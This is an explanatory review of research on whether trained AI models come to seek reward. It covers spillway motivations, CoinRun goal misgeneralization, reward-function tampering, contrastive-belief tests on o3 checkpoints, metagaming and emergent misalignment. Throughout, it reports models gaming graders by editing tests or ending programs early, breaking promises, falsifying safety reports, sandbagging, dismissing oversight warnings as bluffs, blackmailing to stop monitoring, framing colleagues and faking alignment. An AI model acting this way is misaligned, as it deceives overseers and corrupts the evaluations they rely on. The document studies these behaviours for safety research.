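If flawed graders are going to strengthen some unwanted motive, developers could try to choose which one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes giving a model a mild desire to score well before reinforcement learning begins. When the model exploits a grader, training should strengthen this desire instead of a desire for power. The desire is called a spillway motivation after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

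The desire should concern only the current task, and developers should be able to satisfy it completely. In deployment, they would tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose the coding agent can't pass a set of tests honestly but could make them appear to pass by ending the program early. During training, it would do so to get the score. In deployment, it would get the same score either way, so its choice would depend on its other motives. The proposal therefore works only if the model still has good motives after training and believes the promise.

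In a related method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that exploiting it counts as following instructions. Redwood Research points to models that still cheated after such training and suggests a spillway as an additional defence.

By teaching a model that score-seeking is acceptable, a spillway could also make it cheat earlier and more often, or connect its new skills so closely to scoring that it works less hard once its score is guaranteed. Promising a maximum score would not reduce cheating that was merely a habit, so the method depends on the general motive that critics doubt training produces. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports preliminary results in which the method reduced cheating in later use, even though training had rewarded cheating.

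## What experiments show about what trained models pursue

A habit of cheating and a general desire for reward can produce exactly the same score, so experimenters can't tell which one a model has from its behaviour on its training tasks. They have to test it in a new situation where the two lead to different actions. The simplest way to create one is to move the object that brought reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

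In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right end of the level.

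The agent's reward was 10 for getting the coin, but running right earned the same reward in every training level. Training therefore gave the agent no reason to learn to get the coin rather than to run right, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

Counting coins alone could have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline that just moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

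Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in 2% of training levels. If running right collects about 55% of displaced coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses only 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 in reward per level, less than 1% of the possible 10. Even a small difference in reward can therefore have a large effect on what an agent learns to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

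Sometimes the reward doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, so its reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

These results support Turner's claim that an agent doesn't automatically adopt the goal its reward specifies. They are weak evidence about whether language models seek reward, because the CoinRun agent's only input was the screen, and it had no information about graders. As Carlsmith pointed out, developers also can't use the same remedy to penalise a model for pursuing reward.

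### Tampering, and Turner's test

A more direct test gives a model the chance to change its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards rewriting its reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials (0.024%), even though the function was clearly broken. He thinks his theory predicted this result. People who worry about reward-seeking cite the same experiment because the model tampered with its reward at all.

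A model that leaves its reward function alone may still be pursuing reward. It might not notice the opportunity to tamper, or it might expect to be caught. Turner points out that the experiment covers only tampering, and that an agent could also choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward. In December 2025 he knew of no experimental data on that possibility and no reliable way to test why an AI had acted as it did.

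He has, however, stated what would prove his prediction wrong. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. This preference comes from standard training, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
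3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

A second, stricter prediction concerns the cause of the behaviour. To refute it, researchers would also need evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about AI in the model's training text, such as the same behaviour in a model trained without such stories.

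The third condition excludes a lot of behaviour that other researchers call reward-seeking. A model that in every trial gave the answer its grader preferred instead of the one its user requested would still not meet the condition if it did not interfere with the signal.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a test for reward-seeking that doesn't depend on tampering (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A new belief about the grader should make little difference to a model that keeps promises because it values honesty, but it could completely change the behaviour of one that keeps them to score well.

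The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method:

1. Another language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the grader prefers A and some other party prefers B.
2. One copy of the model under test trains to predict this text. A second copy trains on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
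3. Both copies attempt the same tasks, without any mention of these preferences in the prompt, and the researchers count how often each does A.

The measurement is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and the other party B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and the other party A

A positive gap means the grader's preference outweighs the other party's. For example, if the copies do A in 80% and 30% of attempts, the gap is 50 percentage points.

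The other party is necessary because a model may assume that different people want the same thing. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about European law, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and followed it. A model that wanted to help users could similarly infer users' wishes from the grader's. The documents also describe only what each party wants, never how AI systems respond, so the model can't just imitate those responses.

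The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. The preferences concerned three Python style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at different points in training. These came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 reasoning model to be more capable, before any safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

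Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the first checkpoint and the last, with an estimated probability of almost 1. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. But in a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 0.17.

A second experiment was about honesty rather than code style. The model could complete a programming task only with a restricted editing tool, and it could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

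| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2, and the late checkpoint's by about 68. In a second test, where the model could falsify a safety report to avoid a penalty, the change again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

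The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The belief that the grader rewards honesty brought the rate down to 9%, while a belief that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty had no comparable effect. In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, reasoned about how a grader would score it, made the promise and then broke it.

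The selection view predicts this result. If the model only had a fixed habit of breaking promises, documents about a grader should not change its behavior so much. The gap was smaller at the early checkpoint, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to these documents. But the result does not meet Turner's test, because the model followed what it thought were the grader's criteria without trying to influence the reward signal. The definition of reward-seeking also doesn't specify ultimate motives, so the 78-point gap doesn't show whether the model is a reward-seeker in Mallen's sense or a schemer.

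### Checking the measurement

To test whether the gap reflects a model's real aim, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, its results showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader over users.

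Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. The model's gap still moved towards users on all four sets, which supports using the method to detect changes in a model. But the result also makes a small positive gap poor evidence that a model puts its grader first.

In a harder test, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the reward depended on unit tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi seemed less deeply affected by the training.

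The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the experiment measured whether the model built a list with a loop or in a single expression. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why a model became more willing to follow its grader's preference between the two. The larger gap is therefore good evidence that learning to exploit a grader can create a more general tendency to please it, at least in one model.

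One weakness of the o3 result is that the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. A model that remembers only what the grader wants isn't knowingly choosing the grader over its users. The late checkpoint also mentioned the instilled preferences more often than the early one did, so some of the increase could come from better recall. Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten tests they had added to their original four, and an attempt could pass it by correctly recalling just one preference.

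The grader may also come to mind more easily in programming tasks because grading and programming are closely related. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but have not done so. Their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

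A cheaper version of the experiment, which stated the preferences in the prompt, produced different results. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not consistently favour it more. For a newer model, GPT-5.5, the preference for the grader was 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but fell to −9 and −5 after the researchers added one line suggesting that the task involved a subtle bug. The researchers think that models recognise such prompts as tests and respond according to what the tester seems to want. This is plausible, and it happens in some transcripts. But the researchers also distrust the prompt-based method because it did not show the increase they expected, so the lack of an increase can't count as independent support for the method that did show one.

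### A stray line about reward

A different prompt-based test did show an increase during the same kind of training. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model must output a number, and a stray line in the prompt indicates that a grader will reward odd numbers, contrary to the instructions. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model.

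The late checkpoint followed hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade" but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying whatever stood out. It also worked out, by reasoning alone, a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some attempts, it decided that the warning was a bluff.

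These results started a dispute about the model's motive. One commenter argued that only a model that wants something close to reward in the current episode would behave this way. A schemer, or a model that wanted people to deploy it, would gain almost nothing from the hint and would risk being retrained. On this reading, the test is an honest test of the kind Mallen describes, and the model has revealed a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking.

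One of the researchers replied that nobody can tell what kind of motive the model has. The model often concluded that nobody would catch it, or that the tester secretly wanted it to follow the hint, so it wasn't knowingly letting itself be caught. Its training had also never given it a reason to appear well behaved. A model with a long-term aim could have learned to go for the reward as a rule of thumb, because that worked throughout its training. Such a model might be right to think that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily for exploiting a toy problem.

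The commenter makes a strong case against the model being a consistent, careful schemer, but these transcripts do not show consistent, careful planning of any kind. The researcher doubts that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it was not capable enough. The disagreement matters more for later models, since developers might take a model's visible pursuit of reward as proof that it has no worse goal.

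### Reasoning about graders

The written reasoning from o3's training is another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what it calls *metagaming*, reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. A model asked to file a safety report is metagaming if it considers whether a hidden program will scan the report for certain words.

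Metagaming increased as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that somebody might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming rose steadily in the report-falsification test while reasoning length stayed about the same.

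A model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming does not show what the model pursues. In one test, metagaming rose while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the last checkpoint before safety training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
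|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a report to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the first test, safety training may have taught the model either to be honest or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. In the second test, both figures rose, so safety training did not reliably remove either the reasoning or the behaviour.

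Throughout this part of training, OpenAI very rarely saw the model successfully exploit its graders, which complicates the selection view. Cotra's argument depends on graders' mistakes, but the model seems to have gained little from them here. Thinking about the grader may have helped in legitimate ways, such as working out what a vague task required. Training would then strengthen attention to graders even when the graders were accurate. OpenAI may also have missed some exploits.

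### The same reward with permission to cheat

Models whose cheating often succeeds can begin to misbehave much more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the main result of *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Models learned to exploit the graders of coding tasks, then began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. With inoculation prompting, which permits the exploits during training, the models still exploited the graders but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

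Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hinted that it could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into it. After training, they measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague.

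Only the models that learned to cheat behaved worse in these tests. When a line in the training prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour, the models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in a replication, found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models they tested.

The grader rewarded the same exploits with and without the permission. If reward alone determined what a model came to pursue, both groups should have turned out alike. The difference fits Turner's account, since the same reward strengthened obedience to an instruction in the group with permission and rule-breaking in the group without it. Proponents of the selection view can also explain the result by appealing to priors. But the simplest version of that view, in which a flawed grader produces an agent interested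 only in its score, does not explain why such an agent would frame a colleague.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment also bears on the methods of Højmark and colleagues. They trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults, rather than giving it permission in the prompt. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. Documents had the intended effect when they linked cheating to ethical opinions that the model had not previously associated with it.

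A model can therefore express a belief from synthetic documents without that belief working as the experimenter intended. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, a belief too shallow to affect behaviour would usually shrink the grader gap, so it is more likely to hide reward-seeking than to falsely suggest it. A comparison between checkpoints is more open to error, because the gap would also grow if the documents influenced the later model more strongly. Højmark and colleagues found that all the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents similarly well, but this does not rule out the problem, because Jose and Stastny's model also passed that kind of check.
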